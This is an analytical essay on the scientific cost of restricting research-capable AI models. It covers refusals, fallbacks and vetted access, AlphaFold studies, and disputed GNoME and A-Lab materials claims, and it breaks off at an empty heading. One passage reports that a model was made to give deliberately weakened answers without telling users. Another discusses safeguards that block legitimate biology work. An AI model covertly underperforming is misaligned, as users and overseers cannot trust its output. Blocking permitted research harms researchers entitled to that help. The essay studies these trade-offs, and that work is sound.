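# How Much Science Is Lost When Research-Capable AI Models Are Restricted? The Evidence on AI and Scientific Progress

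## What is restricted, and what counts as its scientific cost

AI systems now do part of the work of scientific research, such as predicting the shapes of molecules, searching the literature, writing analysis code and suggesting experiments. The companies that build the most capable systems limit how people may use them, especially in biology and chemistry, because the skills that help develop drugs may also help develop weapons. These limits also hinder legitimate researchers, to a degree that depends on how much AI speeds up science and what researchers can use when the best tool is unavailable.

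A research-capable model is any AI system that can do or substantially assist skilled scientific work. The term covers two very different kinds of system, specialised models and general assistants. A specialised model performs a single prediction task. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure from its sequence of amino acids. A general assistant is a large language model (a system trained mostly on text, which answers in text and can run other software) that scientists use for many kinds of work. One example is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Its research version, Claude Science, can analyse literature, run multi-step analyses, draw charts and draft manuscripts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workspace built specifically for researchers*. It can also call specialised models as tools, including OpenFold3,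 which predicts molecular structures much as AlphaFold does.

So a biologist who loses the assistant still has the structure predictor, but not the help in running it and interpreting the results. OpenAI calls GPT-Rosalind a "specialized model", which can be misleading here. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents it as a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which makes it a general assistant with a narrower subject.

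### Why developers restrict research ability

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from ordinary medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who saw only the requests such scientists might type into an AI assistant would have trouble telling them from an attacker's. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as research.

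In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June 2026, outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model could give a malicious user help unavailable anywhere else. If that is right, it also affects how much science would be lost by blocking the model. A model that gave an attacker nothing beyond what a good search engine provides would probably give a biologist little more, so blocking it would do little harm to research. Where the case for a block is strong, the loss to science is likely to be large too.

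### The forms a restriction takes

A refusal leaves the user without an answer. In a fallback, the system sends the blocked request to a less capable model, which answers instead. Under vetted access, the developer checks an applicant's identity and purpose, then supplies a version with fewer safeguards. A developer can also withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Governments can impose limits too, for instance through export controls.

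Refusals and fallbacks usually depend on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for guarded subjects. When the classifier on Fable 5 flags a guarded biology request, the request goes to Opus 5, a weaker Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation pauses instead if the user has turned off automatic switching, and programmers who connect their own software to the model get no fallback unless they set one up. The classifiers also scan uploaded files and web search results, so an attached paper can trigger a block even when the question itself would not. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive.

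Anthropic now combines filters with vetted access. Since November 2026 it has offered one underlying model under two names, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is open to everyone but has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2. The public version still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

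OpenAI similarly reserved access to GPT-Rosalind at its launch for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and keep strong security controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Another OpenAI scheme is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Conditions like these suit a drug company or a large university better than a three-person laboratory. A vetting scheme mostly holds back people who cannot meet the terms or never apply, and it delays everyone else until the check is complete.

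Hidden restrictions are harder to study, because a researcher who does not know that an answer was weakened has no reason to complain or try another tool, and surveys would miss the loss. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had it give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI research without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its support page has since listed a narrow set of AI development tasks among those that fall back visibly.

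### The cost as a difference between two worlds

The scientific cost of a restriction is the difference between the science done without it and the science done with it. Under the restriction, researchers use the best substitute they can find, which may be another model, another tool or unaided work. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so the other has to be estimated.

The science lost to a restriction can be smaller than the total benefit of AI to science. In an invented example, a laboratory wants to design a protein that binds to a virus. Its staff would need ten weeks without AI, six with an older assistant that anyone can use, and five with the newest assistant, whose developer blocks this kind of work. AI could save the laboratory up to five weeks, but the restriction delays the design by only one week because the staff can still use the older assistant. Without the older assistant,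 the restriction would delay it by five weeks.

Some published scores allow a rough comparison of this sort. On a 24-hour test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users get, and 82.6% for Opus 5.5. This 2.5-point gap probably understates what an ordinary biologist loses, because Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, and because Fable 5.2 sends blocked biology requests to the older Opus 5, for which there is no score. No one knows how a point on such a test translates into research.

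The same table reports a test of scientific research tasks on which Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The two are the same model, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks that trigger the safeguards. A loss of 0.7 points across a mixed set of tasks is compatible with a severe loss in virology, because the safeguards would barely change the average if few of the tasks involved restricted subjects.

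The losses from individual restrictions also can't simply be added together to get the total. Imagine that two companies sell assistants that could each design the protein in five weeks, and that no other tool helps. If one company blocks the work, the laboratory switches to the other and loses almost nothing. If both block it, the laboratory loses five weeks. Someone who studied either block alone would correctly estimate a loss near zero but miss the combined effect of both. This matters because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the same subjects. Anthropic told academic users in August 2026 that biologists and chemists would stay limited to its Opus-class models for the time being, and how much that hurt them depended partly on what OpenAI and others allowed that month.

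The baseline for measuring the loss is also open to dispute. Anthropic says the real alternative to releasing Fable 5 with a broad filter was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a better filter. Compared with that delay, the filtered release helped physicists and programmers and left biologists little worse off. Unrestricted release, even if no developer would have chosen it, is still the right baseline for measuring everything the safeguard takes away, and therefore how much a more precise classifier or faster vetting could restore.

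A restriction often only delays research. A biologist whom Fable 5 refused to help in the summer of 2026 could apply for Mythos 5.2 by November. If the application succeeds, the loss is a delay of some months, unless a grant ran out or a rival published first in the meantime. Any formula for the loss has to separate delayed work from work that never happens.

### Four levels of benefit

"Science done" can mean several things, and the size of the cost depends heavily on which one an investigator measures. There are four levels:

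1. time saved on a task
2. output of a project
3. discoveries that survive checking
4. value to society

Time saved on a task is the easiest to observe, but the time spent checking the output has to be subtracted. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* reports that Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle, to whom Anthropic had given early access, said Claude Science put together literature reviews far more quickly than people do. It also made occasional mistakes, and his team had to check the reviews carefully.

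Project output means papers, datasets, working code or candidate molecules. Speeding up a task raises output only if that task was holding the project up. Suppose the laboratory with the virus protein needs twenty weeks of physical testing after the design is ready. The blocked assistant would cut the design stage by a sixth, but it would shorten the whole project only from twenty-six weeks to twenty-five, or about 4%. Testing is the bottleneck, the slow step that limits how much the project gains when other steps get faster. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, argue more generally that gains in some tasks may do little for scientific progress while other essential tasks stay slow.

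A discovery survives checking when a physical experiment, a replication by another group or, in mathematics, a verified proof confirms it. In biology this mostly means experiments on real cells and chemicals, run by people or machines in a wet lab. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said that the final test in biology would remain laboratory work for some time, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. His statement runs against his company's interest in promoting what its software can do alone.

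Research has value to society when a treatment reaches patients or a material reaches a factory, long after the initial discovery. Axios reported that, as of April 2026, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had made it through phase 3 trials, the large patient trials that normally precede approval. Many drug candidates fail for reasons that better design would not fix, and Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that much of the work of speeding up drug development has more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks than with scientific capability.

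Most studies measure task time or project output because these can be measured within weeks or months. Showing that a drug works takes years, by which time the model that helped design it is long out of date. But gains in task time or project output need not lead to gains at higher levels, such as more working drugs. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) count at least five ways of measuring research productivity and argue that they do not move together. Publication counts, citations and speed at writing and coding have risen with AI use, while novelty and breakthroughs have not. The evidence on novelty and breakthroughs is weaker than it looks, since the studies they cite for it date from 2011 to 2023, too early to capture much effect from current assistants. Their warning about which measures to trust still stands, because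 a paper that helps its author's career may add little to what anyone else knows.

Time saved can also understate the loss, because it leaves out projects that nobody would have started without the tool. Stephen Francis, a brain-cancer researcher in San Francisco who also had early access, told Mackenzie that Claude Science often lists the analyses he already had in mind and then a couple that he had not thought of. Measuring the time saved on the analyses he had planned would leave out the new ones.

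### How the studies work

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who gets the tool. If the groups are large enough, talent, experience and motivation are spread evenly across them, so a difference in results comes from the tool. A trial of AI against no AI estimates the total benefit, which was five weeks for the invented laboratory. To estimate how much science is lost to a restriction, the comparison group would have to work with the substitute.

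Researchers can't randomly assign a whole field of science to use a tool or go without it, so they look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some scientists and leaves similar ones alone. The release of AlphaFold served as one, and a sudden loss of access to a tool can too. Researchers usually estimate the effect with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group. For example, if laboratories affected by a new tool go from 20 papers a year to 26 while comparable unaffected laboratories go from 20 to 24, four of the six extra papers would probably have come anyway, and the method attributes the other two to the tool. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years,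 but they can't prove that this would have continued. If the comparison laboratories start using the tool too, the estimated effect shrinks.

A case report describes one project and is usually written by the people who ran it or the company whose model they used. One confirmed case can show that something is possible. But case reports have no comparison group, and people seldom write up failed attempts, so even a large collection of them is weak evidence of how often AI helps or how much time it saves on average.

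Usage logs record what people ask an assistant to do. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Liao and colleagues, who all work for OpenAI or under contract to it, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan and also ran a survey. These logs show which tasks scientists hand over and how often they come back to question an answer, but not what those scientists would have done without the assistant. They also cover only people who chose to use it, so a virologist who gave up after a few blocked requests is no longer in the data.

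## AlphaFold as a natural experiment

AlphaFold 2 has probably left a clearer record of its effects than any other AI tool in science. The tool, which Google DeepMind released in July 2021, predicts the folded shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. After about fifty years of such work, structural biologists had solved the shapes of around 130,000 proteins, fewer than one in a thousand of those known.

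### What the model does

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes AlphaFold's inputs as a protein's amino-acid sequence, an aligned set of related sequences from other species and, optionally, the known structure of a similar protein. Most of the information comes from the related sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across many species, they probably sit close together in the folded protein. A neural network combines many such hints into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they solve, and on the system's own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had solved.

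AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape and gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely that part of the prediction would match an experiment. Above 90, both the backbone of the chain and its side groups are reliable, while between 70 and 90 only the backbone is reliable. Scores below 50 usually mark stretches that have no fixed shape.

AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong even where its confidence score is high. Hill and Stein cite a 2024 comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which Terwilliger and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the amino acids with very high scores were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer often needs the shape the protein takes with a particular molecule attached.

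### Why July 2021 makes a good test

In a blind contest held every two years since 1994, research groups predict protein structures that experimentalists have solved but not yet published. Through 2016 the winners rarely averaged above 40 on a 100-point accuracy scale. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in late 2020, about the level the assessors treat as equal to an experiment. The result shocked the field. In July 2021 DeepMind published the code and a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins.

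AlphaFold arrived suddenly, did one well-defined job and cost nothing, so rich laboratories did not get it first. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of Hill and Stein's paper by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulated it, ranks the release among the sharpest AI shocks any science has had. The release also affected research on some proteins much more than others. A prediction added little for a protein that already had an experimental structure, so these proteins can serve as the less affected group in a difference-in-differences comparison. Because journals require authors to deposit their structures, the Protein Data Bank holds nearly all published structures.

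The main weakness of this natural experiment is that AlphaFold was released during the Covid-19 pandemic, which drew a lot of protein research towards one virus. Hill and Stein exclude coronavirus proteins, and including them hardly changes their results.

### Laboratories kept doing the experiments

Hill and Stein, economists at Northwestern University and the University of California, Berkeley, first asked whether laboratories had stopped doing the work that AlphaFold might replace. They counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, after removing near-identical batches. Deposits continued at about the same rate after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, if not slightly faster. Papers reporting new structures also kept appearing in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* at the old rate. Scientists were still starting new experiments, since over 60% of the structures deposited near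 the end of the period came from data collected after the release. They also did not shift to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. AlphaFold's average confidence score for the proteins they solved fell by one point, while scores typically vary by more than ten.

This part of the study has no comparison group. Hill and Stein compare the field with its own past, so a flat line could also mean that AlphaFold raised output while something else lowered it. They also warn that structural biologists may keep solving structures because they were trained to, even after the results stop being useful. Top journals still publish the work, which counts somewhat against this.

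Scientists did change how they did the experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the method behind about three-quarters of the structures, researchers usually need a similar known structure as a starting point for interpreting their data. Before AlphaFold, that structure had to come from a close relative of the protein that someone had already solved. Among proteins with no solved relative at all, just under half of the projects used a starting structure before the release, and that share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By early 2024, more than half of the projects that lacked a close relative and reported a starting structure had taken it from AlphaFold.

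A starting structure makes the analysis easier and faster, so this result is relevant to the first of the four levels of benefit, time saved on a task. But Hill and Stein did not measure the time saved. The number of deposits is a measure of project output and arguably of discoveries that survive checking, since each deposit is based on a physical experiment.

### More research on neglected proteins

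Hill and Stein had a proper comparison group for the wider effects. They studied 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a database whose curators read the literature and link good papers to each protein. The control group is the about 8% of these proteins that had an experimental structure before July 2021. The other 92% got their first detailed structure from AlphaFold. Hill and Stein counted the papers linked to each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that only report a structure.

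The two groups followed similar trends until the release. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how one counts papers that discuss several proteins. By 2024 the gain had reached 35 to 40%. The gain shrinks to between 7 and 17% if proteins with a fairly distant solved relative also count as solved.

In one of the linked papers, published in *Cell* in 2024, Andrea Pauli's laboratory used AlphaFold to study fertilisation in zebrafish. The team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the unsolved structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein with no known role in reproduction. From the prediction, the team guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer, and then confirmed this by experiment.

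The gain of 16 to 25% is relative to solved proteins, so it doesn't measure how much the total amount of research grew. Hill and Stein's coefficients for the plain count of papers imply that papers on solved proteins fell by about 39% after 2021, while papers on unsolved proteins fell by about 29%, a relative gain of 16%. Most of the fall is probably an artefact, because SwissProt's curators need years to catch up with recent papers. Even so, the design can only show that attention shifted towards unsolved proteins, and some of the scientists who took them up may have moved from other proteins.

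It is also unclear whether AlphaFold caused all of the shift. Hill and Stein note that papers about unsolved proteins cite AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers about solved ones, but only about 2% of all protein papers from 2024 cite it. If AlphaFold raised research on unsolved proteins by 35 to 40%, it should account for roughly a quarter of that year's papers on them, far more than the few per cent that cite it. Hill and Stein suggest that many users don't cite the tool. Alternatively, curators with a backlog may turn first to papers on little-known proteins, which would inflate the gain in the most recent years.

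A second comparison supports the direction of the effect. DeepMind made no predictions for chains shorter than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein compared unsolved proteins just above and below that length. Research on those with a prediction rose about 14 times relative to the others, but the estimate for 2024 could be anywhere from 2 to 200 times.

### No visible change in drug development yet

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so an early step in drug development is to test whether candidate molecules bind to it. Hill and Stein counted these tests in ChEMBL, a public database, and found no significant shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures.

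This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The estimate is a relative rise of about 2%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. An effect as large as the one on basic research would be well within that range. Drug companies also keep many of their results private, so ChEMBL misses them.

If the lack of an effect is real, it has at least two possible explanations. One is that structural biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine. Hill and Stein doubt this, because an American government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that a structure is not enough, and that scientists must first work out what a protein does and whether it plays a part in a disease. If so, the recent growth in basic research on neglected proteins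 is a necessary first step. *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (Mitchum, 2026) quotes Hill making a stronger claim, that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up. His data are consistent with this but don't establish it.

Three years is a short time in this field. Hill and Stein cite the HIV drug saquinavir, which American regulators approved in 1995, six years after researchers published the structure of its target. Special rules for the AIDS emergency sped up that approval. The process usually takes 10 to 15 years, so a project that began with a 2021 prediction would reach patients in the 2030s. The study therefore measures project output in basic research and the first stage of drug development, but does not yet measure value to society.

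### Scientists who build on AlphaFold

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, studied people and papers instead of proteins. They work at the Innovation Growth Lab, which advises governments on innovation policy. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Lab states that it kept control of the method and conclusions and that DeepMind did none of the analysis.

They assembled about 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures and traced which of them cite the main AlphaFold 2 papers, directly or through a chain of citations. They compared the citing work with ordinary structural biology and with other prominent new methods from the same years, both AI-based and not.

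Researchers and laboratories that built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than the baseline, a bigger gain than users of other new methods had. They also tended to work on less familiar proteins. Their paper output rose far less, by 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories, and the laboratory figure was only marginally significant. Users of the other new methods mostly had similar gains in papers.

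Selection could bias these comparisons because scientists choose whether to use AlphaFold. A 2026 working paper by Zhengyi Yu, cited by Hill and Stein, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson match users with non-users who had similar careers beforehand, but say they cannot rule out differences in funding or plans, and that a citation is only a rough sign of use. Users of other methods had a similar gain in papers, which also suggests that part of the gain among AlphaFold users reflects the kind of scientist who takes up new tools early.

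Rough arithmetic can reconcile the 45 to 49% figure with the flat total of deposits. Papers that cite AlphaFold account for 20.5% of the structures that laboratories deposited in 2024 (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026, *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*). If the researchers who wrote those papers would have deposited about a third fewer structures without AlphaFold, it raised the total by only about 7%. Normal variation in quarterly counts could easily hide a rise of that size.

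This study comes closest to measuring the later levels of benefit, but its evidence is indirect. Papers that cite AlphaFold are about twice as likely as baseline papers to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers and laboratories behind them show no such increase. Patents cite AlphaFold-linked research and researchers 23 to 34% more often, and the other new methods show similar increases. Citations in patents and clinical articles do not show that the research has led to a treatment that works.

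### Did AlphaFold broaden structural biology?

A tool that learns from past experiments might encourage scientists to stay where data are already plentiful, but it could also make unfamiliar proteins less risky to study. Two preprints from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about which happened, partly because they measure the breadth of research differently.

Sun and colleagues sorted 245,396 deposited structures into groups of proteins whose sequences are at least 70% identical. They call a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group, ignoring deposits from the preceding year to allow for projects already under way. Before AlphaFold, the average share of novel structures in a project fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release the fall stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend.

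The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence and in papers that cite AlphaFold. Papers that don't cite it showed no break in trend. This difference is less conclusive than it seems, because scientists working on unfamiliar proteins have the most reason to use a prediction, and so to cite AlphaFold. The 4.4-point estimate also depends on extending the earlier decline in a straight line, but a falling share has to level off eventually.

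Mohnen and Gans measured the fraction of amino acids that AlphaFold predicts well, with a score of 70 or more, in each of 530,495 proteins. They then tested whether laboratories' work changed more on well-predicted proteins than on badly predicted ones between 2017 and 2025, controlling for other differences that might have affected the trend. For a protein that AlphaFold predicts well throughout, total structure deposits rose by 41%. Further deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%, while first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase.

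They measured breadth by arranging the proteins in a family tree of similar sequences and calculating how far each one lies from the nearest protein with a structure from before 2017. The proteins whose structures laboratories did solve for the first time after the release were closer than before to proteins with known structures. Structures showing proteins in new shapes or with other molecules attached became more common, while first structures for entire sequence families and structures with an entirely new fold became rarer.

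Mohnen and Gans explain this with two opposing effects of a good prediction. It reduces the value of an experiment that would only reveal the same basic shape, and it makes experiments on how the protein moves or binds cheaper. They see some benefit in this result, because later AI systems also need data on movement and binding. But they worry that too few laboratories will take on proteins with remote structures, because these structures would help train later systems while the laboratories that solve them get little of that benefit.

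If a protein is 60% identical to one solved years ago, Sun and colleagues' 70% rule puts it in a new group, so its first structure counts as novel. Mohnen and Gans group proteins at 50%, so they would normally put it in the same family as the solved protein and treat its structure as an addition to that family. Proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence almost always fold in the same way, so Mohnen and Gans's measure is better for identifying new shapes. Sun and colleagues' measure is also useful because it shows whether scientists are taking up proteins that had been left alone.

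Sun and colleagues compare the whole field with its own past, so they could mistake the effect of another change after 2021 for that of AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with one another, so they would miss any effect that raised interest in all of them equally. Their sample also leaves out proteins outside SwissProt, which include many of the most obscure ones.

Some of the disagreement remains after these allowances. Sun and colleagues find the halt in the decline mainly among confidently predicted proteins, while Mohnen and Gans find fewer firsts in a protein family as predictions get better. The 41% rise is also hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's results. The proteins that laboratories solve mostly have high scores, so a true 41% increase in work on high-scoring proteins should have shown up in the total by early 2024, and it didn't. Part of the 41% may instead reflect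 a decline in work on badly predicted proteins. Hill and Stein also cite a working paper by Jerry Qian, who found the opposite pattern, with structural biologists moving away from the best-predicted proteins within narrow classes.

Studies agree more about scientists who use structures without solving them. Sun and colleagues found 248,191 papers that draw on structural knowledge and compared them with other papers that mention genes. By 2025, the papers that use structures were about 5 percentage points more likely to deal with genes that had no experimental structure, relative to the other papers and the earlier trend. This matches Hill and Stein's result, which used different data and a different control group. I therefore trust the finding that AlphaFold drew biologists towards neglected proteins more than any claim about new folds.

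### How far the case carries over

AlphaFold had unusually favourable conditions. Scientists had agreed on what a correct answer looked like, a regular contest measured progress towards it, and laboratories had spent decades filling a public archive with training examples. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson limit their conclusion to clearly defined bottleneck problems with existing data. A general assistant works on literature reviews, analysis plans and code, where nobody keeps a comparable record of right answers, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence of how much such an assistant adds.

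Scientists without AlphaFold also had worse alternatives than biologists blocked from a research-capable model. For most proteins, they had either no detailed structure or an experiment costing $100,000, while a blocked biologist usually still has a weaker AI assistant. The AlphaFold studies estimate the gain from a tool with no good substitute, so they probably overstate how much science a restriction would prevent. Hill and Stein's choice of control group is consistent with this, because they assume that a prediction adds little where a good structure already exists.

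Free access also matters. AlphaFold had no fee or application form, yet papers citing it did not account for a fifth of new structures until 2024. A tool that required vetting would probably spread more slowly. DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which it released in 2024 on a restricted server for non-commercial use.

The drug development result may carry over better, since it depends on bottlenecks that exist whichever tool a scientist uses. But a general assistant can help with several steps at once, including finding out what a protein does. If it helps with enough of them, the AlphaFold case would understate the assistant's effect on drug development.

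The AlphaFold release did include one restriction. According to Hill and Stein, DeepMind and its partner, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, left viral proteins out of the database for safety reasons. Virologists could still run the public code themselves, so the omission was more an inconvenience than a loss of capability. Comparing research on viral proteins with research on other unsolved proteins might show how the omission affected research, although the surge in coronavirus research would make the comparison difficult. Hill and Stein exclude viral proteins from their main analysis, so their estimates don't measure this effect.

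## Predicted materials and drug candidates, checked in the laboratory

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that already exist. When researchers use AI to look for new materials or drugs, they get a list of candidates that may never have been made. A laboratory may fail to make a candidate, an old paper may already describe it, or it may turn out to be useless. Headline figures usually count every candidate, and they shrink as people check them.

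### How a model proposes a crystal

Most of the materials work concerns inorganic crystals, solids such as salts, oxides and alloys whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. The simplest way to propose a new crystal is to replace one element in a known crystal with a similar element. Whether the result could exist depends largely on its energy. Researchers count a compound as stable if no mixture of other substances with the same elements in the same overall proportions has a lower energy.

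In an invented example, elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −200 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt), counting the pure elements as zero. A model proposes A₃B, with an energy of −110. The same atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with half the atoms in each, at an average of −100. A₃B has the lower energy, so it counts as stable. If someone later finds A₂B at −170, three-quarters of the atoms in A₃B could form A₂B, leaving the rest as pure A, for an average of about −128. A₃B would then no longer count as stable. Researchers call the boundary formed by the stable compounds the convex hull, and they judge a candidate by its distance from that boundary.

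Researchers usually calculate a crystal's energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics that treats the crystal as if it were at absolute zero. A neural network trained on DFT results is less accurate but much faster, so it can screen far more candidates.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Google DeepMind used a set of networks named GNoME to screen more than a billion candidates, mostly modified versions of known crystals (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). The researchers ran DFT on the most promising ones, added the results to the training data and repeated the cycle six times. At the start, DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the structures that the networks picked as stable. By the end, it confirmed over 80%.

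The search found 2.2 million structures below the old hull. Many competed with each other, as A₃B and A₂B do, leaving 381,000 on the updated hull. Earlier work had identified about 48,000 stable crystals, so Merchant and colleagues claimed "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

All the figures so far come from computer calculations. The 80% hit rate measures how often the networks' predictions match DFT calculations, which can be wrong. When the team repeated the test with a more accurate version of DFT, 84% of the two- and three-element crystals were still calculated to be stable.

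The laboratory evidence consists of 736 predicted crystals that other scientists had made independently. This is a good sign for the method, because GNoME's starting data ended in March 2021. But those scientists worked without GNoME, so it didn't contribute to making any of them. The 736 crystals are about 0.2% of 381,000, but that isn't a success rate because it doesn't account for how many of the others anyone tried to make.

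Two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), checked part of the list by hand in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found scant evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the 384,870 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these entries make up about 11% of the list.

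Their more serious objection concerns disorder. Terbium and samarium, for example, are so alike chemically that they share the same positions at random in a real crystal. DFT models materials at absolute zero, where there is always some ordered arrangement with each element in its own positions. The database then lists this arrangement as a new compound, although a furnace would almost certainly produce a disordered mixture with a known structure.

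Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a counterpart for each in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known crystals. Even if a quarter of the entries had no known counterpart, a draw of ten would miss them all about one time in twenty. This sample is too small to refute the claim by Merchant and colleagues that GNoME found 45,500 new structure types, though artificial ordering may account for many of them.

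*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined 5,000 GNoME structures and found that only 3.6% used a combination of elements that appears in the ICSD after 1980, but 76.8% had a familiar ratio of atoms. This suggests that GNoME mostly put unusual combinations of elements into familiar ratios, although the structures came from a curated public release that may be more novel than the full list. An unusual combination can still be valuable if it has a useful property, but Cheetham and Seshadri note that nobody has shown this for any of the entries. They would reserve the word "material" for a compound that has some function.

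### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, a Berkeley group published what looked like the missing laboratory test. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. For each target compound, a model trained on published recipes suggests up to five mixtures of starting powders, and another model picks the temperature. Robot arms mix, heat and grind the powders and load them into an X-ray machine, and other models identify the product. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the software uses the failed reactions to choose the next mixture.

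The original paper reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets were calculated to be stable or very nearly stable in the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and the group had cross-checked them against DeepMind's data.

The dispute that followed was about how to read the X-ray results. Each crystal scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern, but some different crystals give almost the same one. This often happens when the only difference is whether two similar elements occupy separate positions or share them at random. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials at all. They found at least one of four faults in 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab group had classed as full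 successes:

- no evidence that the elements had separated as predicted, although chemists already knew a disordered version (24 products)
- a very poor fit between the claimed structure and the measured pattern (18)
- an analysis that used a different structure from the predicted one (8)
- a compound that the ICSD already listed (3)

Five of the products belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a lead-antimony pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues think these are very likely disordered compounds that chemists described in the 1980s. But they had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they don't claim their fits are definitive.

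In January 2026 the A-Lab group accepted part of the criticism. In the peer-reviewed *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes, called the other four inconclusive and dropped one compound that they had included in the training data by mistake. The count became 36 of 57. They also said that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

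The two sides now disagree less than the figures of 36 and zero suggest. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, so their 36 includes materials that are only close to the target. Running 353 recipes in 17 days is still an achievement in automation. But an estimate of scientific progress should count only materials that chemists did not already have, and the corrected paper no longer claims any.

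A quick search could have raised doubts about whether the A-Lab's compounds were new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes software that took a few seconds to find close matches in the ICSD for all 43 A-Lab products, including the partial successes. Two of the products had the same composition as an existing entry. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, still repeats the old figure of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

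### How often predictions come true

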